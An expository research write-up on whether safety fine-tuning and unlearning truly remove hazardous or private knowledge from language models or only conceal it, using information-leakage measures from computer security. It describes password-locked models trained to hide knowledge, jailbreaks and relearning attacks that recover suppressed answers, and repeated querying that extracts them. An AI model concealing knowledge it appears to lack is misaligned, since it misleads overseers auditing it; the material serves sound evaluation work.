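# Measuring with information leakage whether safety fine-tuning removes knowledge from a language model or conceals it

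## What is the difference between removing knowledge from a model and concealing it?

Developers use safety fine-tuning, after a language model's main training, to stop it from producing certain material, such as help with a weapon, a private person's details or the text of a novel. Afterwards, the model refuses questions about that material or answers them incorrectly. The training may have removed the knowledge, so that no method can recover it from the model, or it may have concealed the knowledge, so that the right prompt, instrument or a little retraining could still bring it out.

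Both possibilities arise in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on four-choice questions about biology that would be useful to a bioweapon maker. The model answered 63.7% correctly, where guessing gives 25%. After a treatment the researchers designed, it scored 31.2%, but it lost only one point on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. The scoring counted whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, so the model could not decline to answer, and its lower score came from choosing wrong answers.

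The authors suspected that a model might keep hazardous knowledge without using it in its answers, so they trained small predictors to find the right answers from its internal states. These did only slightly better than chance, and the authors concluded that the treatment does more than mask the knowledge. Later in the paper, they note that they altered only three layers of the network and that their method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The fall from 63.7% to 31.2% is consistent with either removal or concealment.

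### What the training changes

A language model consists mainly of its weights, typically billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. When a prompt comes in, software splits it into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its share of the weights to compute new numbers, called activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into output probabilities, which are used to choose the next token. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) writes the scoring step as $V = WR + b$, where $R$ is the last layer's activation, $V$ is the list of scores, and $W$ and $b$ are weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

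Fine-tuning could therefore lower the right answer's score by changing only $W$ and $b$. $R$ would stay the same, so it would still contain all the information it had about the right answer.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. Li and colleagues call it the primary safeguard against misuse, and note that attackers get round it with adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks. The training is not designed to remove knowledge, and it does not penalise the model for retaining the answers to requests it declines.

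Unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. Researchers call the material to be removed the forget set and the material to be kept the retain set. Concept erasure transforms a model's activations so that a predictor can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them, such as a person's gender. If the transformation is a separate step between layers, the weights that produced the attribute remain, and anyone who has the weights can skip that step.

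### The main unlearning methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the next tokens in the forget set less probable instead of more. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that this worked with little or no harm to larger models. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that general ability fell quickly to zero and the model produced gibberish. They attribute this to the objective having no lower bound. In their toy example, a sample that the model has already forgotten continues to change the weights as much as before. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, which is meant to preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities.

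Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), borrows from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones. Take the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divide it by the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, and call the ratio $r$. The developer also chooses a positive number $\beta$, which controls how far the model may move from the original. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

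$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^{\beta}).$$

Once the answer is much less probable than it used to be, $r$ is near zero, the loss is near its minimum, and training pushes the probability down less and less. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

SimNPO, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), removes the original model from NPO's formula and uses the answer's average log-probability per token. Their paper, *Simplicity Prevails*, reports better results than NPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO models often drifted away from the original because nothing tied them to it, and that general ability dropped sharply, even with training on the retain set.

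Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues applied to Zephyr-7B, changes the model's activations at one chosen layer. It pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a scaled-up vector in a fixed random direction, so that they are harder for later layers to use. A second term in the loss keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

These objectives reward low probabilities or scrambled activations, not removal itself, and a model can produce either in more than one way. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations for the same inputs before and after unlearning and found them nearly unchanged through the first two-thirds of the layers, diverging sharply only towards the output. The paper takes this as evidence that the encoded knowledge is largely intact. That is plausible, but overall similarity is a coarse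 measure, and a small change could in principle be enough to remove the knowledge.

In *Seamless Deception* (2026), researchers used the same algorithms to deliberately train models to conceal knowledge. They copied the questions in a forget set, put a password in front of each copy, and added the copies to the retain set. The training then rewards a model for answering when the password is there and for failing when it is not. Gradient ascent is one of the algorithms that produce this concealment.

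### The retrained model and three benchmarks

The obvious standard for unlearning is a model that never saw the material. Researchers call this the retrained model, and they make it by removing that material, the forget set, from the training data and training again from scratch on the rest. If an unlearned model is indistinguishable from the retrained one, the unlearning has worked. This comparison is mostly impractical for large models. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that the training data are too large for a second run and that outside auditors often cannot access them.

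Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by inventing the knowledge. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and fine-tuned models on them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the others. Since the models learned these facts in fine-tuning, producing a reference model that was never trained on the forgotten authors takes only another short fine-tuning run. TOFU measures how probable a reworded true answer is under each model compared with several false ones, then tests statistically whether the unlearned model differs from the reference. None of the four baseline methods did well. Maini and colleagues also raised a question that better scores would not settle, which is how anyone can know that the information is gone if a model always abstains when asked about a person.

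*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria. The unlearned model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or let anyone detect that it was in the training data. The model should also keep its other abilities, and unlearning should still work when the forget set is large or when removal requests come one after another. Most of the eight methods tested reduced reproduction and question answering to some degree, but only one avoided severe "privacy leakage", the paper's term for failing the detection criterion.

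A method can fail that criterion by lowering the probability of the forget set too far. A model assigns an ordinary level of probability to text it has never seen, and if unlearning pushes the forget set far below that level, the gap reveals that the model was once trained on it. On the news articles, *GROM* (2026) reports detection scores above 100 for NPO and gradient difference. The retrained model scores 0, and a positive score means overshoot. The same paper reports that gradient ascent and gradient difference wiped out nearly all the retained knowledge along with the forget set.

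WMDP, the source of the Zephyr-7B questions, tests for dangerous knowledge rather than private information. It has 3,668 expert-written questions on biological, chemical and computer security. They cover knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, such as its precursors and components, because publishing the hazardous part would defeat the purpose. Li and colleagues withheld another 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and Zephyr-7B was about as accurate on those as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. WMDP comes with no retrained model, so a low score can only be compared with guessing.

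Even where a retrained model exists, matching it on tests doesn't show that knowledge has been removed. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that stores what it learned from the Harry Potter books in a separate component, called a "sink". With the sink off, the model predicts the books only as well as a retrained model does. With the sink on, its knowledge of the books returns. Deleting the sink removes that knowledge and switching it off only conceals it, but the test results are the same either way.

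### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state the condition for removal in terms of the model's weights. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. In an imagined world, it was founded in 1949, the training documents give that year, and developers train and unlearn a model in the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between that world and ours. They can differ by chance, because training is partly random, but not because of the year.

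In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer to the question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. All three are random variables, because $\theta$ depends on what $Y$ turned out to be. Unlearning has removed the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about $Y$ is one bit. A model that has memorised the year contains that bit, and still contains it after refusal training teaches it never to mention the year.

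A model computes its activations, probabilities and text from its weights and the prompt, so if the weights carry no information about $Y$, no prompt from someone ignorant of the year can extract any. But a model that never states the year may still hold the full bit in its weights. Wrong answers don't prove removal either. Suppose that unlearning makes a model always pick the false year, so that it answers 1949 in our world and 1948 in the other. Its accuracy is zero, whereas a model that has lost the fact should score at chance, and anyone who knows about the treatment can recover the true year by picking the other one.

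Nobody can train a large model in two versions of the world to measure directly how much knowledge remains after unlearning. Deeb and Roger instead estimate it with an attack: they fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the suppressed facts and test whether others come back.

The definition also works only for facts that nobody could guess, as its authors acknowledge. Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is knows that it is not a million years old, so general knowledge already narrows down the founding date. A model that had never seen the date would still have that information, and would fail the test unless it lost the general knowledge too. Asking whether the year was 1948 or 1949 avoids this problem if all the documents that give the year are in the forget set, because little else a model learns would help it choose. For a fact like that, the retrained model meets the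 zero-information condition and the two standards agree.

Many facts that people want removed can be inferred from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model which no longer recalls a fact directly can often reconstruct it by reasoning from related facts that unlearning left in place. Whether such a fact is still "in" the model is partly a matter of definition, since a model retrained without the fact might also reconstruct it.

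Skills are even harder to test. A skill such as writing code has parts that support each other, so a model that relearns some of them gets help with the rest, and there is no single unknown answer to use as $Y$. Deeb and Roger say that their test does not cover skills. They had to filter WMDP before using it, because some of its questions test skills and others depend on the same piece of information. The line between skills and facts is not sharp, since writing Python depends on knowing its syntax, which is much like a list of facts. But evidence that a method removes knowledge of dates is poor evidence that it removes the ability to write an exploit, because a model with enough general programming skill might work out how to do so from scratch.

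### Who holds the weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read its activations, switch off parts of it and fine-tune it without limit or oversight. They can try to extract any information that remains in the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. For this kind of release, almost the only question that matters is whether the knowledge was removed or concealed. Li and colleagues state that their approach does not address relearning in open models.

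The difference between removal and concealment matters less when people can use the model only through an interface. A customer sees text and perhaps token probabilities, and the company can log requests, close accounts and change its safeguards later, so concealment that withstands prompting may be enough. Li and colleagues exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model because, they argue, a company can always apply unlearning just before it serves the model. They also suggest giving vetted researchers the original version, and a company that did so would be choosing to keep the knowledge.

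Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety doesn't strictly require removing knowledge. They argue for removal because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and easy to overestimate. One of their examples is RMU, which held up well against many automated attacks before people broke it with handwritten prompts.

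## How does computer security measure how much a system leaks?

Deeb and Roger's zero-information condition for removal is all or nothing. Computer security has an equally strict rule, called noninterference, under which nothing public may depend on anything secret. Many useful systems cannot satisfy it. A login screen that rejects a password reveals that the real one is different, and an election result reveals a little about the individual votes. Researchers in the field of quantitative information flow therefore measure how much information a system leaks, and treat noninterference as the case where the amount is zero.

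### Secrets, priors and channels

The secret, $X$, is the value that an adversary wants to learn. The prior, $\pi$, is the probability the adversary gives each possible value of the secret before observing anything. The observable, $Y$, is what the adversary then sees. The channel, $C$, is a table with a row for each value of the secret and a column for each value of the observable. Its entry $C_{xy}$ is the probability of observing $y$ when the secret is $x$, so each row sums to 1. The theory assumes that the adversary knows both the prior and the channel, although in practice an auditor may have to estimate the channel from samples.

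Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, use this small channel as an example:

| Secret | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $x_3$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

Suppose the three secrets are equally likely. Multiplying every entry by 1/3 gives the probability of each combination of secret and observable, and adding the entries in each column gives the probabilities of the four observables, which are 1/2, 5/18, 5/36 and 1/12. Dividing each column by its total gives the adversary's new beliefs, called the posterior. After $y_1$, the secret is $x_1$ with probability 2/3 and $x_3$ with probability 1/3. After $y_2$ or $y_3$, it is $x_2$ with probability 3/5 and $x_3$ with probability 2/5. After $y_4$, it is certainly $x_2$.

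Since $y_2$ and $y_3$ lead to the same posterior, the adversary gains nothing by telling them apart. *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) merges such columns. Leakage depends only on which posteriors can arise and how often each one does.

### Shannon leakage

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits:

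$$H(\pi) = -\sum_x \pi_x \log_2 \pi_x.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 32-bit number chosen uniformly at random has an entropy of 32 bits. Shannon leakage is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors, weighted by how often each arises. It equals the mutual information between the secret and the observable, which Deeb and Roger require to be zero.

In the example, the adversary starts with $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits of uncertainty. The entropy falls to 0.918 bits after $y_1$, to 0.971 after $y_2$ or $y_3$, and to zero after $y_4$. The weighted average is 0.864 bits, so the channel leaks $1.585 - 0.864 = 0.721$ bits.

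For a program that makes no random choices, Shannon leakage is zero exactly when the program satisfies noninterference. Nonzero values often seem sensible too. For example, a program that copies the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit secret leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 unknown. But these cases don't establish that a system leaking 9 bits is more dangerous than one leaking 8.

### Smith's two programs

In 2009, the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith showed that it need not be. *Quantitative security* (2025), course slides from Aarhus University, reproduces his argument. He compares two programs that handle a secret equally likely to be any $8k$-bit number, where $k$ is at least 2.

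- The "jackpot" program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1.
- The "low-bits" program always prints the last $k+1$ bits of the secret.

Neither program makes random choices, so the Shannon leakage of each is simply the entropy of its output. The jackpot program prints 1 with probability 7/8. Each of the secrets divisible by 8 appears with probability $2^{-8k}$, and together they account for the remaining 1/8. The leakage is therefore

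$$\tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{7} + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8k \approx k + 0.169.$$

The low-bits program leaks $k+1$ bits, so by this measure it is slightly the worse of the two.

With $k=8$, the secret has 64 bits. The jackpot program leaks about 8.17 of them, and the low-bits program leaks 9. An adversary who watches the jackpot program can guess the secret on the first try slightly more than one time in eight. The low-bits program leaves 55 bits unknown, so a single guess has about one chance in 36 quadrillion of being right. For any $k$, the chance with the low-bits program is $2^{-(7k-1)}$.

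Fano's inequality uses the remaining Shannon entropy to put a lower limit on the chance of guessing wrong, but the limit can be very weak. For the program that copies 5 bits out of 32, it gives an error rate of at least 0.81, when the true rate is about 0.9999999925. Nobody can tighten the inequality in general, because its limit is already close to the true error rate for Smith's jackpot program.

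A model could plausibly still leak knowledge after safety fine-tuning, refusing nearly every version of a question but answering a few in full.

### Vulnerability and min-entropy leakage

Smith's remedy was to measure the guess directly. Vulnerability is the probability that the adversary's best single guess is right. Before and after observing, it is

$$V(\pi) = \max_x \pi_x, \qquad V(\pi,C) = \sum_y \max_x \pi_x C_{xy}.$$

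Min-entropy leakage is $\log_2(V_{\text{after}}/V_{\text{before}})$, where $V$ is the probability that the adversary's best guess of the secret is right, before or after seeing the channel's output. The name comes from min-entropy, which is $-\log_2 V$. In the three-secret example, the best guess is right with probability 1/3 beforehand and $1/3 + 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3$ afterwards. The probability doubles, so the channel leaks 1 bit.

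When the secret is uniform and the program makes no random choices, the leakage is $\log_2$ of the number of different outputs. The low-bits program has $2^{k+1}$ outputs and still leaks $k+1$ bits. The jackpot program has $2^{8k-3}+1$ outputs, so its leakage rises to just over $8k-3$ bits. For the 64-bit secret, the jackpot program leaks about 61 bits and the low-bits program leaks 9, so the ranking now matches the risk that an attacker guesses the secret on the first try.

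Smith noticed that his measure gives almost the same min-entropy leakage for the jackpot program and a third program that poses a different threat. This "all-but-three" program always prints everything except the last three bits, so it never reveals the full secret but always narrows it down to eight candidates. That is worse if the adversary has several guesses. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the jackpot program may be worse, because the adversary knows when the output is the real secret and can avoid guessing the rest of the time. Smith doubted that a single number could cover such cases, but defended the single guess as a basic concern.

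Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when an observer has learned something important. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, one person in 125 has cancer, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 7% of those who do not. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9.4%. But "no cancer" remains the best single guess whatever the result, so the test does not improve the observer's chance of guessing correctly.

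### g-leakage

Mário Alvim, Smith and two colleagues proposed a more general measure in 2012. The adversary chooses an action $w$ from a set of possible actions, and a gain function $g(w,x)$ specifies what that action is worth when the secret is $x$. The adversary's best expected gain, called g-vulnerability, is

$$V_g(\pi) = \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w,x)$$

before observing, and

$$V_g(\pi,C) = \sum_y \max_w \sum_x \pi_x C_{xy}\, g(w,x)$$

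afterwards. The maximum is inside the sum over $y$ because the adversary can choose a different action for each observable. Additive g-leakage is the difference between the two values. Multiplicative g-leakage is $\log_2$ of their ratio.

The gain function describes what the adversary wants:

- For an exact guess, the gain is 1 if $w=x$ and 0 otherwise, which gives back ordinary vulnerability.
- For a partial guess, the gain is 1 for getting some property of the secret right, such as whether it is $x_1$.
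- For several guesses, each action is a set of values, and the gain is 1 if the secret is among them.
- For a guess with a penalty, a wrong answer might cost 1, and the adversary may also decline to guess and gain 0.

These gain functions give different results for the same three-secret channel:

| What the adversary wants | Best gain before | Best gain after | Additive leakage | Multiplicative leakage |
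|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact secret, one guess | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 bit |
| Whether the secret is $x_1$ | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.32 bits |
| Exact secret, two guesses | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.58 bits |
| Exact secret, wrong guess costs 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | undefined |

Gain functions also resolve the comparison that troubled Smith. An adversary allowed eight guesses always succeeds against the all-but-three program but succeeds only about one time in eight against the jackpot program. If the adversary instead has one optional guess, which scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, the expected gain from the jackpot program is 1/8. The expected gain from the all-but-three program is 0, because a guess would be wrong seven times out of eight and the adversary does better by declining.

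A gain function can also give partial credit to a guess that is close to correct. An adversary looking for the year the World Health Organization was founded might get most of the value from a guess that is off by one year. But someone has to decide how much credit a close guess gets, and the measured leakage depends on that decision.

Alvim and colleagues show that Shannon leakage is a special case, the additive leakage for a particular gain function. The adversary announces a probability for every possible secret, and the gain is the logarithm of the probability announced for the true one. The adversary does best by announcing its actual beliefs, and its expected gain is then the negative of the Shannon entropy. Shannon leakage therefore measures how much the observable improves a forecast of the secret, which is why it can be a poor guide to the success of a single guess.

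### Ratios and differences

Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi proposed the additive measure as an alternative to Smith's ratio in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (2009). The same leak can look large by one measure and small by the other.

Alvim and colleagues give the example of 1,000 users who each have a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals the password of one user picked at random. The chance of guessing the complete list rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$. For an adversary who needs only one user's password, no matter whose, the expected gain rises from $2^{-10}$ to 1. The multiplicative leakage is 10 bits in both cases, but the additive leakage is negligible in the first and about 0.999 in the second.

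Differences can mislead as well. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 are both differences of 0.3, but the first takes the adversary from almost no chance to a good one. Alvim and colleagues suggest as a rough rule that a leak is significant only if both measures are large. When the gains are sums of money, an attacker can compare the difference with the cost of the attack.

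For a fixed prior and gain function, the ratio and the difference always agree on which of two channels leaks more. Both channels have the same $V_g(\pi)$, so the one with the higher $V_g(\pi,C)$ leaks more by either measure. But the ratio is undefined when $V_g(\pi)$ is zero, as in the last row of the table.

### The data-processing inequality

Suppose that a system passes its output through a further step, such as a filter or added noise, and the adversary sees only the final result. If $B$ is the original channel and $R$ is the further step, the combined channel is the matrix product $BR$. The data-processing inequality states that, for every prior and gain function,

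$$V_g(\pi, BR) \le V_g(\pi, B).$$

The proof is that someone who sees the output of $B$ can run $R$ on it privately and then take whatever action is best for someone who sees only the final result. They can therefore do at least as well as that person. The same inequality holds for Shannon leakage, and it is why a model's text cannot reveal more about an answer than its weights do.

The inequality assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't account for how processing can make information much easier to use. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so all the measures above count the product as revealing them completely, even if nobody can factor it. Printing the primes as well would leak nothing more by these measures, but it would help a real attacker enormously. McIver and colleagues acknowledge this limit and outline a version of vulnerability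 that restricts the adversary to strategies a computer can carry out efficiently.

### Capacity, a bound for every prior and gain function

An auditor rarely knows what an adversary already believes or wants. Capacity deals with the first problem by taking the largest leakage that a channel can have under any prior. For min-entropy leakage, it has a simple formula, called min-capacity:

$$\mathcal{ML}(C) = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x C_{xy}.$$

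The maximum leakage over all priors is calculated by adding up the largest entry in each column of the channel and taking the logarithm. Braun and colleagues prove that the uniform prior always reaches this maximum.

A theorem from the 2012 work on g-leakage deals with the second problem. It states that min-capacity bounds multiplicative g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function. To see why, replace each $C_{xy}$ in the formula for $V_g(\pi,C)$ with the largest entry in its column. When no gain is negative, this can only increase the result, so

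$$V_g(\pi,C) \le \sum_y \Big(\max_{x'} C_{x'y}\Big) \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w,x) = V_g(\pi)\sum_y \max_{x'} C_{x'y}.$$

Dividing by $V_g(\pi)$ and taking logarithms gives the theorem. In the three-secret example, the column maxima are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 2. An adversary with non-negative gains can therefore at most double their expected gain, whatever they believed beforehand. The theorem does not cover the row with a penalty because that row uses a negative gain.

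For any prior that gives every secret some probability, Alvim and colleagues construct a gain function that reaches this bound. It makes a correct guess more valuable the less probable the secret was. In the cancer example, correctly guessing "cancer" is worth 1 and correctly guessing "no cancer" is worth 1/124. The leakage then rises from zero to $\log_2(0.90+0.93)$, or about 0.87 bits. Zero leakage, measured by exact guesses under one prior, is therefore weak evidence that a channel is harmless.

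Shannon leakage also has a capacity, which never exceeds min-capacity. Braun and colleagues compare two channels, each with three secrets and three observables, where each secret produces its matching observable with probability 2/3. The first channel spreads its errors evenly over the other two observables, while the second only ever produces one wrong observable for a given secret. Both double the chance of a correct guess under a uniform prior, so both have a min-capacity of 1 bit. But their Shannon capacities are 1/3 and 2/3 of a bit, and this difference matters if the adversary has two guesses, which succeed five times out of six with the first channel and every time with the second.

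Capacity also limits what a system can leak about secrets that it never handles but that people can infer from its output. Alvim and colleagues borrow a well-known example from privacy research, in which an adversary knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. Statistics about the height of Lithuanian women then reveal Turing's height. The capacity of the channel that releases the statistics limits how much they can reveal about Turing, whatever connections the adversary knows of.

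Information theorists use a measure called "maximal leakage", which allows the adversary to guess any function of the secret, including a randomised one. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) explains that this measure is identical to min-capacity, so the wider choice of guesses gives the adversary no further advantage.

The bound is more informative for some channels than for others. With only two observables, min-capacity cannot exceed 1 bit, because each column's largest entry is at most 1. With whole paragraphs as observables, it may be too large to rule out much. Additive leakage has no equally convenient formula. Even for exact guesses, the worst prior need not be uniform, and Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether the worst case exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete, so no efficient general method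 is known.

### When is one system safer than another?

A low capacity limits how much a system can leak. Comparing two systems is harder, because which one leaks more may depend on the prior and the gain function. The data-processing inequality shows that channel $A$ never leaks more than channel $B$, for any prior or gain function, if $A$ is a processed version of $B$, so that $A=BR$ for some channel $R$.

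McIver and colleagues prove that if $A$ leaks no more than $B$ under every prior and gain function, then someone who sees the output of $B$ can simulate $A$ by processing that output. Security researchers call this relation refinement, and statisticians call it the Blackwell order, after David Blackwell, who studied it around 1950 as a way to compare experiments.

The proof treats each channel as a point in space whose coordinates are the entries in its table. The channels that one can make by processing $B$ form a closed convex set, a shape with no dents. If $A$ lies outside this set, a flat surface separates $A$ from the set. After rescaling, the numbers that describe the surface's slope form a gain function for which $A$ leaks more than $B$ under a uniform prior.

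Exact guesses alone are not enough to establish refinement. McIver and colleagues give these two channels, each with three secrets:

| Secret | $A$: $y_1$ | $A$: $y_2$ | $B$: $z_1$ | $B$: $z_2$ | $B$: $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For an adversary who gets one guess at the exact secret, $A$ never leaks more than $B$, whatever the prior. With equally likely secrets, the guess is right with probability 17/36 under $A$ and 1/2 under $B$. But another adversary may only want to know whether the secret is $x_3$. Without observing anything, this adversary can answer "no" and be right with probability 2/3. Observing the output of $A$ raises that probability to 25/36, while observing the output of $B$ does not change it. $A$ is therefore not safer than $B$ for every purpose. For the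 same reason, a lower score on a multiple-choice test does not by itself show that one model is safer than another against every adversary.

### What averages hide

Every measure so far averages over the observables. In the three-secret example, the adversary's best guess is right 2/3 of the time, but $y_4$, which appears one time in twelve, reveals the secret with certainty. A max-case measure uses only the most revealing observable, so it gives a vulnerability of 1 here. Zarrabian and Sadeghi relate the capacity of this measure to local differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any single output can reveal.

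Measuring only the worst case can exaggerate a leak. Suppose a program checks whether a random 64-bit password equals one particular value. A "yes" reveals the password, so the max-case vulnerability is 1, the same as for a program that always prints the password. But "yes" is so rare that, on average, the checker only raises the chance of a correct guess from $2^{-64}$ to $2^{-63}$.

Monitoring software may need to measure how much a system has leaked during the current run, so that it can stop the run. The traditional approach compares the adversary's uncertainty about the secret before and after the observed output. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) shows that this can give misleading results. In one of its examples, the secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. The program prints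 *a* if the secret is 00 and *b* otherwise. After seeing *b*, the adversary knows that the first bit is 1. But the two remaining secrets are equally likely, whereas 00 was by far the most likely before, so the entropy rises from about 0.67 bits to 1 bit and the traditional calculation gives a leakage of about −0.33 bits.

Their explanation is that the calculation uses the prior both to determine what the adversary would have done without the observation and to judge how well that would have worked. After *b*, the prior is no longer a good guide to how well an action would work. Soares and colleagues therefore use the adversary's belief to choose the action and a separate baseline, the best available knowledge, to score it. They imagine two partners, Bob, who acts on the prior, and Alice, who acts on the posterior. They score both actions using Alice's posterior, and the leakage is how much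 better Alice's action scores than Bob's.

With a logarithmic score, Bob loses 4 bits and Alice loses 1, so observing *b* leaks 3 bits. If each must guess the secret exactly, Bob guesses 00 and is certainly wrong, while Alice is right half the time, so the additive leakage is 1/2. Averaged over both outputs, the new measure agrees with ordinary leakage. For this program, the average Shannon leakage is about 0.54 bits, although one run in eight leaks 3 bits.

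The data-processing inequality can also fail in a single run. In another of their examples, a health database gives a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability 1/3. Engineers then add a second step that changes half of the yeses to no. Suppose the true answer is no, the first step reports yes, and the second step changes it back to no. Someone who sees the first report guesses yes and is wrong, while someone who sees only the final report guesses no and is right. The second step makes the database safer on average, but in this run it helps the adversary. Comparing only two states of knowledge avoids the problem, because an action chosen from the better-informed posterior never does worse when its expected score is computed from that same posterior. The reversal appears only when the engineers score both observers against the true answer, which the engineers know.

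## How can a language model be treated as a leaking system and its leakage estimated?

Smith's two programs are only a few lines long, so a reader can work out their channels from the code. A language model's channel would be a table with a column for every possible reply, which is too large to write down. An auditor therefore has to decide what the table would describe and then estimate the leakage from examples.

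### The four choices an auditor makes

For refusal training and unlearning, the natural secret is the answer to a suppressed question, such as which of four options is correct. Privacy researchers more often choose membership, which is whether a particular text was in the training data. Membership is a yes-or-no secret, so a model can leak at most one bit about it. A model can leak one of these secrets without the other. For example, unlearning that goes too far can reveal that a model was trained on a novel even though the model can no longer reproduce a line of it.

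The prior should describe what someone could guess without the model. If the people who wrote a test tended to make the correct option the longest, a reader who knows nothing about the subject can beat the 25% expected from random guessing, and an auditor who assumes 25% will wrongly attribute the difference to the model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) describes the same mistake in tests of membership, meaning whether a text was in the training data. For example, an auditor might compare books published before 2020 that a model is known to have trained on with books published after 2023. Vocabulary and topics reveal a book's age, so a classifier can separate the two groups even if the model's outputs don't depend on its training data at all.

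Auditors who control the training avoid this by choosing at random whether to include each text. An outsider with a finished model cannot do that, so Cebere and colleagues estimate, from the text alone, how probable it is that each text was in the training data. One of their two corrections treats the text itself as a source of leakage and subtracts its contribution from the total, which can badly understate the model's leakage when the two groups are very different. The other gives less weight to guesses about texts whose membership was already more predictable. In their experiments, which included the small language model GPT-2, ignoring the difference between the groups could produce false findings of leakage.

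For unlearning, the adversary's prior can be based on a model retrained without the forget set. If an adversary could infer an answer using that model, the unlearned model has not leaked the answer from the forget set.

The observable may be one reply, many replies, token probabilities, activations or the weights. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) treats a model's reply as a channel whose observable is the reply's text, token probabilities or visible reasoning.

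Even a refusal may carry information, because its wording or length can vary with the secret. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that a trained decoder could often recover a private value from the harmless-looking text of models that had correctly refused to disclose it. The value was in the prompt, not the weights, so this does not prove that suppressed knowledge leaks in the same way. But an auditor who only checks whether the answer appears in the text may miss some of the leakage.

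The auditor's gain function has to set how heavily to penalize a wrong guess. A student cheating on a quiz loses little by guessing wrong, but someone following a dangerous laboratory procedure may lose a great deal and would rather have no answer than a doubtful one.

### A model that states the answer one time in twenty

Suppose a question has four equally likely answers. The model gives the same refusal 95% of the time, whatever the correct answer is, and states the correct answer the other 5%.

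The adversary starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A refusal leaves all of it in place and a stated answer removes it, so the Shannon leakage of one reply is $0.05 \times 2 = 0.10$ bits. The best guess is right with probability

$$0.95 \times \tfrac14 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.2875,$$

which gives a min-entropy leakage of $\log_2(0.2875/0.25) \approx 0.20$ bits. Since the prior is uniform, 0.20 bits is also the channel's min-capacity.

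If the adversary asks twenty times and the replies are independent, the chance that none of the replies contains the answer is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the adversary learns the answer.

| | One reply | Twenty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer appears | 5% | 64% |
| Chance that the best guess is right | 28.75% | 73% |
| Shannon leakage | 0.10 bits | 1.28 bits |
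| Min-entropy leakage | 0.20 bits | 1.55 bits |
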